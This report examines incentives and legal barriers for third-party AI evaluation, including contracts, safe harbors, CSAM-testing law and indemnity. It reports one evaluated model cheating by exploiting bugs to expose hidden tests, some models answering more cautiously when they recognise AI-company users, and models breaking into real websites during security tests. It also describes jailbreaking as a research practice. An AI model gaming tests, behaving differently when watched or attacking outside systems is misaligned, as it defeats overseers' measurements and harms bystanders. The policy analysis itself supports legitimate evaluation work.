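# Incentives for rigorous third-party AI evaluation: indemnity, payment, and access to models and training data

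## Who evaluates AI models from outside, and what they gain and risk

In third-party AI evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI model test the model and check claims about its safety. That company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is called the developer, and it controls who may use the model and how. Third-party evaluators range from lone academics to government institutes. They measure abilities that could do harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also look for signs that a model deceives its users, and try to get past the safeguards that should make it refuse dangerous requests.

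Developers run tests of this sort themselves and publish summaries in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticizing reliance on these tests alone: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see a structural conflict of interest because a developer competing on capability, speed and market position also decides whether its own product is too risky to release.

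An evaluation measures or describes some property of a model or of the organisation running it. An audit checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A rigorous evaluation or audit goes deep enough that it would probably find a serious problem if one existed, and it reports its methods and their limits. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

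### The kinds of evaluator

Uninvited researchers have no agreement with the developer. They test what any customer can use, or they download a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it up) the developer has released. They choose their own questions and can publish without anyone's approval, but they risk losing their accounts or facing a legal claim. Most outside assessment relies on public products and information, according to Brundage and colleagues, who think such work is valuable but too limited to support real assurances. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced models, occasionally works uninvited. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Three of them, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement.

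Contracted evaluators test models at the developer's invitation and on agreed terms, often before public release. Some charge a fee. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims), generally asks for fair market pay and refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, according to its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). METR accepts free use of AI companies' models but no money from them, and relies mainly on donations.

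Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16 (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The terms look much more restrictive than its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

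Governments have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The international network of such bodies, NAAIMES (2026), has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. A state institute does not depend on developers' fees, but it needs developers' cooperation. UK AISI credited Anthropic and OpenAI with providing the in-depth access its work required, including non-public tools and details of safeguards.

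Finally, some laws require companies to hire an auditor. New York City passed one in 2021 for AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. California and dozens of countries now want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

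### One contracted evaluation, step by step

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Its report, read alongside contract excerpts that OpenAI had published the previous November, lets a reader follow an ordinary engagement from beginning to end. (OpenAI presents the excerpts as illustrative, so METR's own contract may differ in wording.)

The developer and evaluator first agree on what to evaluate. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several options. An outside laboratory can apply its own methods to an open question, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. It can instead review the developer's methods, an option OpenAI preferred when the experiments needed infrastructure that few outsiders have. Individual experts can also try the model on tasks from their own field and score its help. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR focused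 more on the model's capabilities than on whether it had bad intentions, because METR thinks limited capability does more than a lack of bad intentions to prevent current models from causing a catastrophe.

Evaluators then sign a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI. According to the excerpts, they keep the right to use their results for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, they disclose nothing confidential, and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. "Confidential Information" covers OpenAI's unreleased models and their outputs, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement itself. In one excerpt, most of the confidentiality obligations end after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

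Next the developer provides the agreed access. With black-box access the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some access to internals, such as the model's reasoning traces or a version with fewer safeguards. With white-box access the evaluator can inspect or work with the weights and the model's internal activity, directly or through a secure system. By default OpenAI offers the versions of its models intended for the public, and it gives deeper access when it thinks the evaluation needs it. METR (2026) received grey-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol. This included the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and a "railfree" version, both through a programming interface, plus the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide for its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire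 about risk.

METR then ran its standard suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same agent software, for example by exploiting bugs to expose a task's hidden tests. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted cheating. Counting it as failure gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

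OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's draft. METR had an informal understanding that they were checking for confidential material, not approving its conclusions, and it says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone in response. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. For that reason, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", while calling it an excellent step forward.

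The review step is routine. METR attached the same notice to its November 2025 report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After the GPT-5 evaluation earlier that year, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and context about an interim report. Finally, the evaluator publishes its report, and the developer usually summarises the work in the system card.

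### Why both sides may settle for less

METR's three estimates took extra work because somebody had to detect the cheating and decide how to treat it. Simply counting successes would have been quicker, but would have produced a horizon of more than 270 hours. Almost every step of an evaluation takes more work when it is done rigorously. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to become more expensive as they provide more confidence, because auditors take less on trust and check more for themselves. At the highest level, auditors could rule out deliberate deception by the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, likewise warns that repeating a developer's tests in full, or attacking a model's safeguards by hand, takes substantial time and resources.

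Models have also become harder to test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and only asked it questions. Evaluators now have to report much more. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the exact system tested, the tools it could use and the software around it among the things to disclose. The model may also notice that it is being tested. Researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce kept the tasks constant but varied who the user appeared to be, and models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The average effect was small. However, Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, and that newer ones no longer do.

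Evaluators who do deeper work also take on security risks, because they have to guard the developer's secrets. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, and the most restricted information is siloed even from other staff. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

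A test can also hurt bystanders. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted on outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations by two partners. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do under conditions close to a real attacker's. At Irregular, a security firm, a configuration mistake connected the models to the internet, and one of them broke into a real website as though it were part of the exercise. UK AISI's case poses the harder problem for rigorous evaluation, because the realistic conditions that made its test informative also made the accident possible.

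An evaluator with an unwelcome finding may also worry that the developer will hire someone else to test its next model. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been publicly attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

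A light test takes little of the developer's staff time, reveals few secrets and seldom puts a launch date at risk. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to provide "only the minimum information necessary". A company that follows this advice can still mention outside testing in its system card, and most readers will not know how much the testers saw. The Center for Democracy and Technology worries more broadly that a badly designed system of assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

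Developers have reasons to want more than that, some of them practical. Brundage and colleagues note that UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. A fault is cheaper to fix before it causes an incident. When OpenAI asked outsiders to review its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, their comments changed the final procedure. A light test late in development can miss a problem altogether. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the recent break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

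Credibility also has commercial value. A careless developer can make similar safety claims to a careful one while spending less on safety, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful one more. Brundage and colleagues argue that rigorous audits would make the difference visible to corporate customers, government purchasers and insurers, and might serve as evidence in court. They concede that if only some companies take part, those companies bear costs that their rivals avoid. Anthropic gives public accountability as another reason for outside evaluation. It cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions.

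### A rule for the evaluator's choice

These gains and risks fit into a simple inequality. It is an illustration only, and all its numbers are invented. An evaluator chooses rigorous over light testing when

V > C + p(1 − s)L + rF

| Term | Meaning | Example | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Extra value of the rigorous result to the evaluator | $300,000 | Payment; better access |
| C | Extra cost of rigorous work | $150,000 | Better access |
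| p | Added chance of a legal or accident loss | 2% | Legal protection; safer test set-ups |
| L | Size of that loss | $10 million | Limits on liability |
| s | Share of the loss that someone else covers | 0, then 0.9 | Indemnity; insurance |
| r | Added chance that an unwelcome finding ends later work | 10% | Guarantees of publication and funding |
| F | Value of that later work | $1 million | Dependence on one developer |

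If nobody shares the loss (s = 0), the evaluator's expected loss is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000. The expected cost of losing later work is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000. With the $150,000 of extra labour, the right side comes to $450,000. That is more than the $300,000 the evaluator stands to gain, so the evaluator declines. Now suppose the developer signs an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover specified losses or claims that fall on the evaluator, and that it covers nine-tenths of the loss. The expected loss drops to $20,000. The other two costs stay the same, so the right side falls to $270,000 and the evaluator goes ahead.

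With these numbers, an indemnity has to cover more than three-quarters of the loss to change the decision on its own. A firm guarantee of publication and future funding that brought r down to zero would not be enough on its own, because the right side would still be $350,000. With both, the indemnity has to cover only a little more than a quarter of the loss. Payment raises V, and on its own it would have to add more than $150,000.

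Better access can lower C, since an evaluator with the right documents does not have to reconstruct them, and it can raise V by making the result more believable. In the GPT-5 evaluation, for example, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). But access can also raise p, because an evaluator who holds more secrets has more to leak.

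The rule treats a 2% chance of losing $10 million as equivalent to a bill for $200,000, but a small non-profit that could not survive the loss would be right to fear it more. The rule also assumes that evaluators act only for gain. METR does its evaluations without pay, and for an organisation like that the later work at stake in F consists mostly of access and influence. A sense of duty, scientific curiosity or a reputation for candour can also lead an evaluator to go ahead with a test that would not be worthwhile under the rule.

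V includes only what the evaluator gains from the result. If a rigorous test keeps a dangerous model off the market, nearly all of the benefit goes to people outside the contract, so an evaluator can reasonably decline work that the public would gladly have paid for. A contracted evaluator also depends on the developer, which has its own concerns about secrets, delay and embarrassment and can refuse the access that rigorous work needs.

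## Legal barriers to testing without the developer's permission, and safe harbors

A researcher who tests a model without a contract has nobody to share a loss with, so s is zero in the inequality above. The added chance of a legal loss, p, depends on rules that companies and legislators mostly wrote with hackers, pirates and sex offenders in mind. The developer can enforce some of these rules. Copyright owners, private individuals and prosecutors can enforce others, and a developer's promise not to sue gives researchers much less protection against them.

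### Terms of service and account bans

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of service, a contract that usually includes a policy on what users may ask for. Much safety testing consists of asking for exactly the forbidden things. Testers write jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards, and see whether it will then produce hate speech, misinformation or abusive images. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of this work. (Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

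Only the developer can enforce its terms. It could sue for breach of contract, but closing the account is quicker and doesn't require a court. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They kept most of the details private to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies had good grounds. The exception is their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Without refunds, repeated suspensions soon cost the user hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard because bans can extend to the user's credit card and email address.

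Access matters more than money, because researchers often need the same accounts for other work. According to Longpre and colleagues, many wait to see what happens to whoever tests first. Some may choose milder attacks than the problem deserves, or share their findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues drew this evidence from informal conversations among themselves and with other colleagues, and they admit that it leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely. The evidence therefore illustrates how fear affects researchers' choices, but doesn't measure how much research goes undone. Social media offers a rough comparison. According to a news report they cite, more than 100 researchers said in 2023 that they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them.

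Researchers can avoid account bans by downloading a model's weights and running it themselves, which is one reason Meta's Llama models became popular with testers. They are still bound by the model's license, and Llama 2's license would end a user's access if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. Testers also often want to study systems that millions of people use, and developers run many of these on their own servers, where account bans still apply.

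### Anti-hacking law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. The company that owns the computer can sue, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges. A hosted model runs on the developer's machines, so the developer could argue that a tester exceeded authorized access by making the model do something the terms prohibit.

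The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* weakened the argument that breaking a developer's terms of service violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. A researcher who uses an ordinary account to ask a model a forbidden question is therefore probably safe under the Act. The legal risk is greater for researchers who evade a ban with a new account, or who use the model to reach other customers' files or the developer's internal systems. Testing whether a model can be used to reach such files and systems has become more relevant as companies connect models to email, code and payment tools.

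Longpre and colleagues point out that companies have used the Act against security researchers. Their AI example, OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, is weaker. OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed, alleging that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to get its evidence. At least one developer, then, was willing to describe adversarial prompting as hacking. But OpenAI was defending itself in a lawsuit with a great deal of money at stake, which doesn't show that a developer would take an academic to court.

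Criminal charges are less likely than they used to be. CyberScoop reports that the US Department of Justice announced four years ago that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The department defines this as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security or safety. Giving worse medical advice to women isn't obviously a security flaw, so the policy may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for it. Companies can also still sue, and a later administration could withdraw the policy.

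### Section 1201 and the 2024 copyright proceeding

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as software, even if they copy nothing. If a model's account checks or safety filters count as locks, bypassing them could break the law. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges if the violator acted willfully and for commercial gain.

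Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions. Security researchers already had one, but its wording left it unclear whether people who look for bias or harmful content were covered. In 2023 a petitioner requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that lobbies for security researchers, proposed one that would cover red teaming for harms other than security flaws. Boucher, an independent researcher who had documented a harm of this kind, urged the Office to accept the council's proposal and described "a real chilling effect" on work like his.

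The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the obstacles in the record came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, through terms of service and account bans, which an exemption from section 1201 could not remove. It also was not persuaded that ordinary prompting, even prompting meant to get past a model's safeguards, involved bypassing an access control. It suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

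This result was better for researchers than it sounds, because the agency that knows section 1201 best had indicated that the section hardly applies to the most common kind of AI test. However, researchers did not get the certainty of a written exemption, and a court could read the statute differently. The section is also more likely to apply to a researcher who breaks encryption to copy a model's weights.

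### Copyright and privacy claims

Models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data, and researchers have extracted both text and images from them. To show that a model has memorised a photograph or a news article, a tester normally has to generate a copy and publish enough of it to convince readers. The copyright owner could object to either step. In the US, the tester would claim fair use. That defence looks good for a short extract in a critical study, but courts decide it case by case, and only after somebody has sued.

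The developer may have its own reason to object to the research. Longpre and colleagues report that Midjourney revised its terms to threaten penalties over research into copyright. The company wrote that if users knowingly infringe and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Personal information raises a similar problem. If the extracted text contains someone's address or medical history, that person may have a privacy claim, and in Europe a data protection authority could ask on what legal basis the researcher holds the data. Both can act regardless of what the developer permits. A tester can lower the risk by deleting the extracted text, but that leaves less evidence for anyone checking the finding later.

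### Tests whose output is itself illegal

Testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime if the model complies. A developer can't authorise an outsider to commit that crime, and usually can't lawfully run the test either. For most other harmful outputs, a tester can request the output, note whether the model complies and discard the result.

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse, describes how US law restricts who may test whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse material. Only law enforcement may generate such material. Reporting hotlines, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, may hold existing images and give others tightly controlled access to them, but they may not test what a model can produce. The police are allowed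 to run the tests but can lack the money or technical skill.

Developers therefore either avoid such tests or use proxies, which replace each type of forbidden content with something harmless. Kale and colleagues tested whether a model could combine two concepts it had only seen separately, since a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might combine those. They trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, with no overlap between the sets. The models could then draw blond people in glasses. In a related experiment they cite, other researchers removed 94% of the images of children from the training data, and the resulting model could still depict children wearing glasses.

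Those results are a good reason to doubt that filtering the training data will be enough. But they provide little evidence about whether one company's finished product, with all its filters, would stop a determined offender, which is what an outside evaluator would most like to know. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn says that red teamers, unlike offenders, are working "with one hand tied behind their backs."

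Federal law also makes it hard to predict which outputs are criminal. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) explains that since a 2002 Supreme Court decision, the First Amendment has protected purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable real child. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious value. A tester can't determine before generating an image whether a court would find it obscene, and few universities or companies would want an employee to risk prosecution.

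Possessing the model can also be an offence. Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly possess a tool designed to create such material. Mai and colleagues describe ways to examine a suspect file without producing any images. In one, researchers pass random noise through an image model with the suspect add-on attached, then classify the add-on by the activity inside the network. This avoids illegal output, but somebody still has to possess the file.

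Intimate images of adults raise some of the same questions. In one study that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers asked 155 face-swapping services to put a face on a nude image, and 70% did so. This tested the services far more directly than a proxy could. But creating an intimate image of a real adult without consent, synthetic or not, is now an offence in England and Wales, so anyone repeating the study there would have to choose the faces carefully.

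#### The UK's testing defence

The UK has decided to let authorised testers check whether AI models can generate abuse images. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested for this material, and so could not tell when their safeguards failed. The bill then before Parliament allowed authorised testing only to investigate abuse-image generators. Home Office minister Lord Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) announced changes that extended the testing to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

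Under section 111 of the resulting *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers write regulations that create the defence, and Parliament has to approve them. A minister then authorises particular testers without another vote. The tests may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology could be used to create it. The regulations can set conditions, make breaching them an offence punishable by a fine, and charge fees to cover the government's costs.

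The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* lists AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely candidates for approval. Section 111 does not rule out independent academics, but they would need a minister's approval and might have to pay a fee, so the scheme is of limited use to anyone who wants to test without first asking permission.

Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but this only gave ministers the power to make the regulations. Testers cannot yet rely on the defence, which Mai and colleagues (several of whom work at UK AISI) still described as "not yet operational" in November.

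The same Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an abuse-image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by August. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says it targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. But if it takes effect before anyone can obtain an authorisation, researchers who keep such a model to study it will face a new legal risk. The Act has a separate defence for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, but it is unclear whether this covers academic work. In August, the list of offences that the testing defence can cover included creating and sharing intimate images of adults, but not the new offence concerning tools that generate such images. Ministers can add to the list by regulation.

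#### Proposals in the United States

Mai and colleagues found no comparable exemption in the US at the federal or state level, but Tech Policy Press reports that Arkansas and some other states included a carve-out for adversarial testing in their possession laws. Neither reports a federal exemption, which matters most to testers because a state carve-out doesn't protect them from federal prosecution.

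This also limits what OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* could achieve by asking states to enable a safe harbor for good-faith prevention work. Pfefferkorn would prefer a narrow federal safe harbor that lets companies red team their models for abuse imagery without fear of prosecution. A bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim would, according to Cornyn's office, encourage companies to screen their training data for abuse images and remove them. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* reports that companies following the bill's guidelines in good faith would get legal protection. That protection is for cleaning a dataset, whereas red teamers need protection while testing the finished model.

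### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

For tests that don't produce illegal material, the developer is usually the most likely source of trouble, and it can promise not to cause any. Security companies had made such promises, called safe harbors, for years. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors proposed extending the idea to AI safety.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users a justification when they enforced their usage policies. The paper found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies already had safe harbors, but these covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts, and left out jailbreaks and harmful outputs. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to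 decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gives little assurance to someone whose findings will embarrass the company.

In the legal half of the proposal, the company promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It makes no claim under section 1201, treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waives any of its terms that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

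A company that offered only a legal safe harbor could keep its promise and still close a researcher's account. Under a technical safe harbor, the company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for this research, and never to limit research because the results might hurt its interests. It offers independent, timely review of research proposals and a transparent process for appealing suspensions, and it reinstates researchers it has penalised by mistake.

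In return, researchers must test only the systems the company has put in scope and report flaws promptly. They must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law. They must not disrupt a service, destroy data or harm users. If a flaw exposes other people's information, they must stop, report the flaw at once and delete every copy of the information.

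These duties come from computer security, where one working example is often enough to prove that a flaw exists. But AI evaluators often need to measure how frequently a problem occurs, such as a model leaking personal data. To do that, they have to keep testing after the first leak, which the stopping rule forbids. The company also decides what is in scope, so it could exclude a product it doesn't want examined.

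### Would misusers claim protection?

A criminal caught asking a model for help with fraud could claim it was research. If companies had to accept such claims without checking them, a safe harbor would weaken the rules that protect everyone else.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people did, judged afterwards, rather than on what they call themselves. It would not cover a fraudster who reported no flaw and used the output on a victim, or anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure policy. The company would keep its duty to prevent misuse and its right to act against it. The argument comes from an earlier proposal for research on social media platforms.

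The reply is convincing for lawsuits, which always come after the event. It is less convincing for account bans, because a company suspends an account to stop something while it is happening. At that moment, a researcher testing what a model knows about explosives may look exactly like someone who wants to build a bomb. Judging the conduct a month later would be fair to the researcher but too late if the user did want to build a bomb, so the company's case for acting first gets stronger as the model's knowledge gets more dangerous.

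The paper proposes two ways round this difficulty. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, give them access through the organisation's own account, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta and the University of Michigan had already set up something similar for social media data. Alternatively, the company could go on suspending accounts as it does now but give researchers a proper appeal afterwards. Vetting protects the public better, but it brings back some of the gatekeeping that uninvited research is supposed to avoid. The paper acknowledges that a company might accept only a few partners and exclude its critics.

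### What companies have adopted since

OpenAI was the first company to act, extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought the limits of the new wording were unclear. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre brought the idea to federal policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists. They argued that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing comparable for AI safety. They also asked for bug bounties for AI flaws and a channel for reporting them.

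The most general attempt so far comes from HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers. Its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched on January 20 (HackerOne, 2026), is a standard statement that any organisation can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of its AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, it builds on HackerOne's 2022 statement for traditional software, which many organisations have adopted. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the new framework also follows the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research.

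A standard text saves researchers from interpreting a different policy for each company. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the framework, since its business depends on companies inviting outsiders to test their systems. The framework protects researchers only if the developer of the model they are testing adopts it, and HackerOne can't force a developer to do so.

#### Bug bounties and flaw disclosure

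A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The company publishes a list of what it wants to hear about, checks each report, and decides whether to pay. OpenAI's older programme rewards people for finding "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". On March 25, 2026, OpenAI added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm even if they don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Two years earlier, Longpre and colleagues had found that companies' bounties and safe harbors were mostly limited to traditional security, and the new programme closes part of that gap.

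Bounties reward a person who finds one striking failure, but a team that spends two months on a careful test and finds nothing wrong normally earns nothing, although its result may be just as useful to the public. The company also chooses which flaws count, so a tester who hopes to be paid has a reason to look where the company is already looking. Klyman and colleagues are more optimistic, and expect even small rewards to achieve a lot because thousands of AI researchers have the skill to find such flaws.

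Researchers also need somewhere to report the flaws they find. In computer security, a researcher usually tells the software's maker and waits to publish until a fix is ready, and a coordinating body can help if several companies are involved. Mai and colleagues say that no comparable body exists for the misuse of generative AI. The computer security practice also assumes that whoever receives the report wants to fix the problem. The operator of a "nudifying" app does not, and a warning may only help the operator hide.

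### What a developer cannot promise

According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page, an organisation that adopts a safe harbor statement treats the research as authorized and protects the researcher from legal action "by them", meaning by that organisation. The statement does not affect anyone else's right to take legal action.

| Claim against the tester | Who can bring it | What the developer's promise does |
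|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms, account ban | The developer | Removes the risk, if the developer keeps its word |
| Civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The developer, or the owner of another affected computer | Removes only the developer's claim |
| Criminal charge under the same Act | Federal prosecutors | Doesn't bind them, but makes it harder to argue that access was unauthorized |
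| Civil claim under section 1201 | Anyone injured by breaking the lock | Removes only the developer's claim |
| Copyright claim over outputs | The copyright owner | Nothing, unless the developer owns the work |
| Privacy claim | The person affected, or a regulator | Nothing |
| Charge over illegal images | Prosecutors | Nothing |

The effect of a promise not to sue depends on where the tester's risk comes from. In the earlier illustration, the tester faced a 2% chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $200,000. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer accounts for three-quarters of that chance and other people for the rest. A completely reliable promise from the developer not to sue would cut the expected loss to $50,000. Adding $150,000 in extra labour and $100,000 for the risk to later work brings the total cost to $300,000, exactly what the tester stands to gain.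 If the developer also promises not to close the tester's account, and this halves the risk to later work, the cost falls to $250,000 and the test is worth doing.

Almost none of the legal risk of studying child abuse imagery comes from the developer, so a private promise would not help researchers much. Only a legislature or a prosecutor can reduce that risk. Longpre and colleagues made this point in 2024, when they limited their proposed legal promise to civil claims and recommended that governments provide their own protection for testing illegal content.

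Researchers may have to pay for a legal defense even if they did nothing wrong. The abstract of the 2024 proposal uses the word "indemnifying", but none of the proposed commitments requires a company to pay a safety researcher's legal bills or damages. If a copyright owner sues, the company only has to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. An evaluator with a contract can ask for more, including an indemnity against third-party claims.

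## Indemnity, liability limits and insurance in evaluation contracts

An evaluator with a contract can settle in advance who pays if a test goes wrong. It can use four tools, each of which deals with different claims.

| Tool | How it works | Claims it covers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue | The developer gives up its own claims over agreed, good-faith work | The developer's | The developer absorbs its own loss |
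| Limitation of liability | The contract caps or excludes what one party can recover from the other | Those between the two parties | The injured party bears whatever exceeds the cap |
| Indemnity | One party promises to cover specified losses or claims that fall on the other | Mainly those of outsiders | Whoever made the promise, up to any cap |
| Insurance | An insurer takes a premium and pays covered claims | Whatever the policy lists | The insurer, up to the policy's limit; the evaluator pays the deductible and any excess |

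Suppose a test damages a hospital's computers. The developer's promise not to sue the evaluator doesn't bind the hospital, and neither does a limitation of liability that the hospital never agreed to. With an indemnity, the hospital can still sue the evaluator, but the developer has to pay some or all of the cost. Insurance works the same way, except that the insurer pays, and only if the policy covers the accident.

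An indemnity can also require the evaluator to protect the developer. PLUS (2026), a society for people who work in professional liability insurance, describes service contracts in which a vendor takes on much or all of its customer's legal risk. Evaluators are vendors too, so an evaluator that signs a developer's standard supplier terms without reading them closely may have agreed to indemnify a company hundreds of times its size.

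### A contractual safe harbor

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, discuss what a contract for work inside a developer should say about legal protection. Their paper comes mainly from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. One option they give is to write a safe harbor into the contract, covering good-faith work within the agreed scope. The contract would list the protected activities and say when protection ends. It could also set a procedure for court orders that demand documents, and preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights. (The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, wants protection from retaliation as well.)

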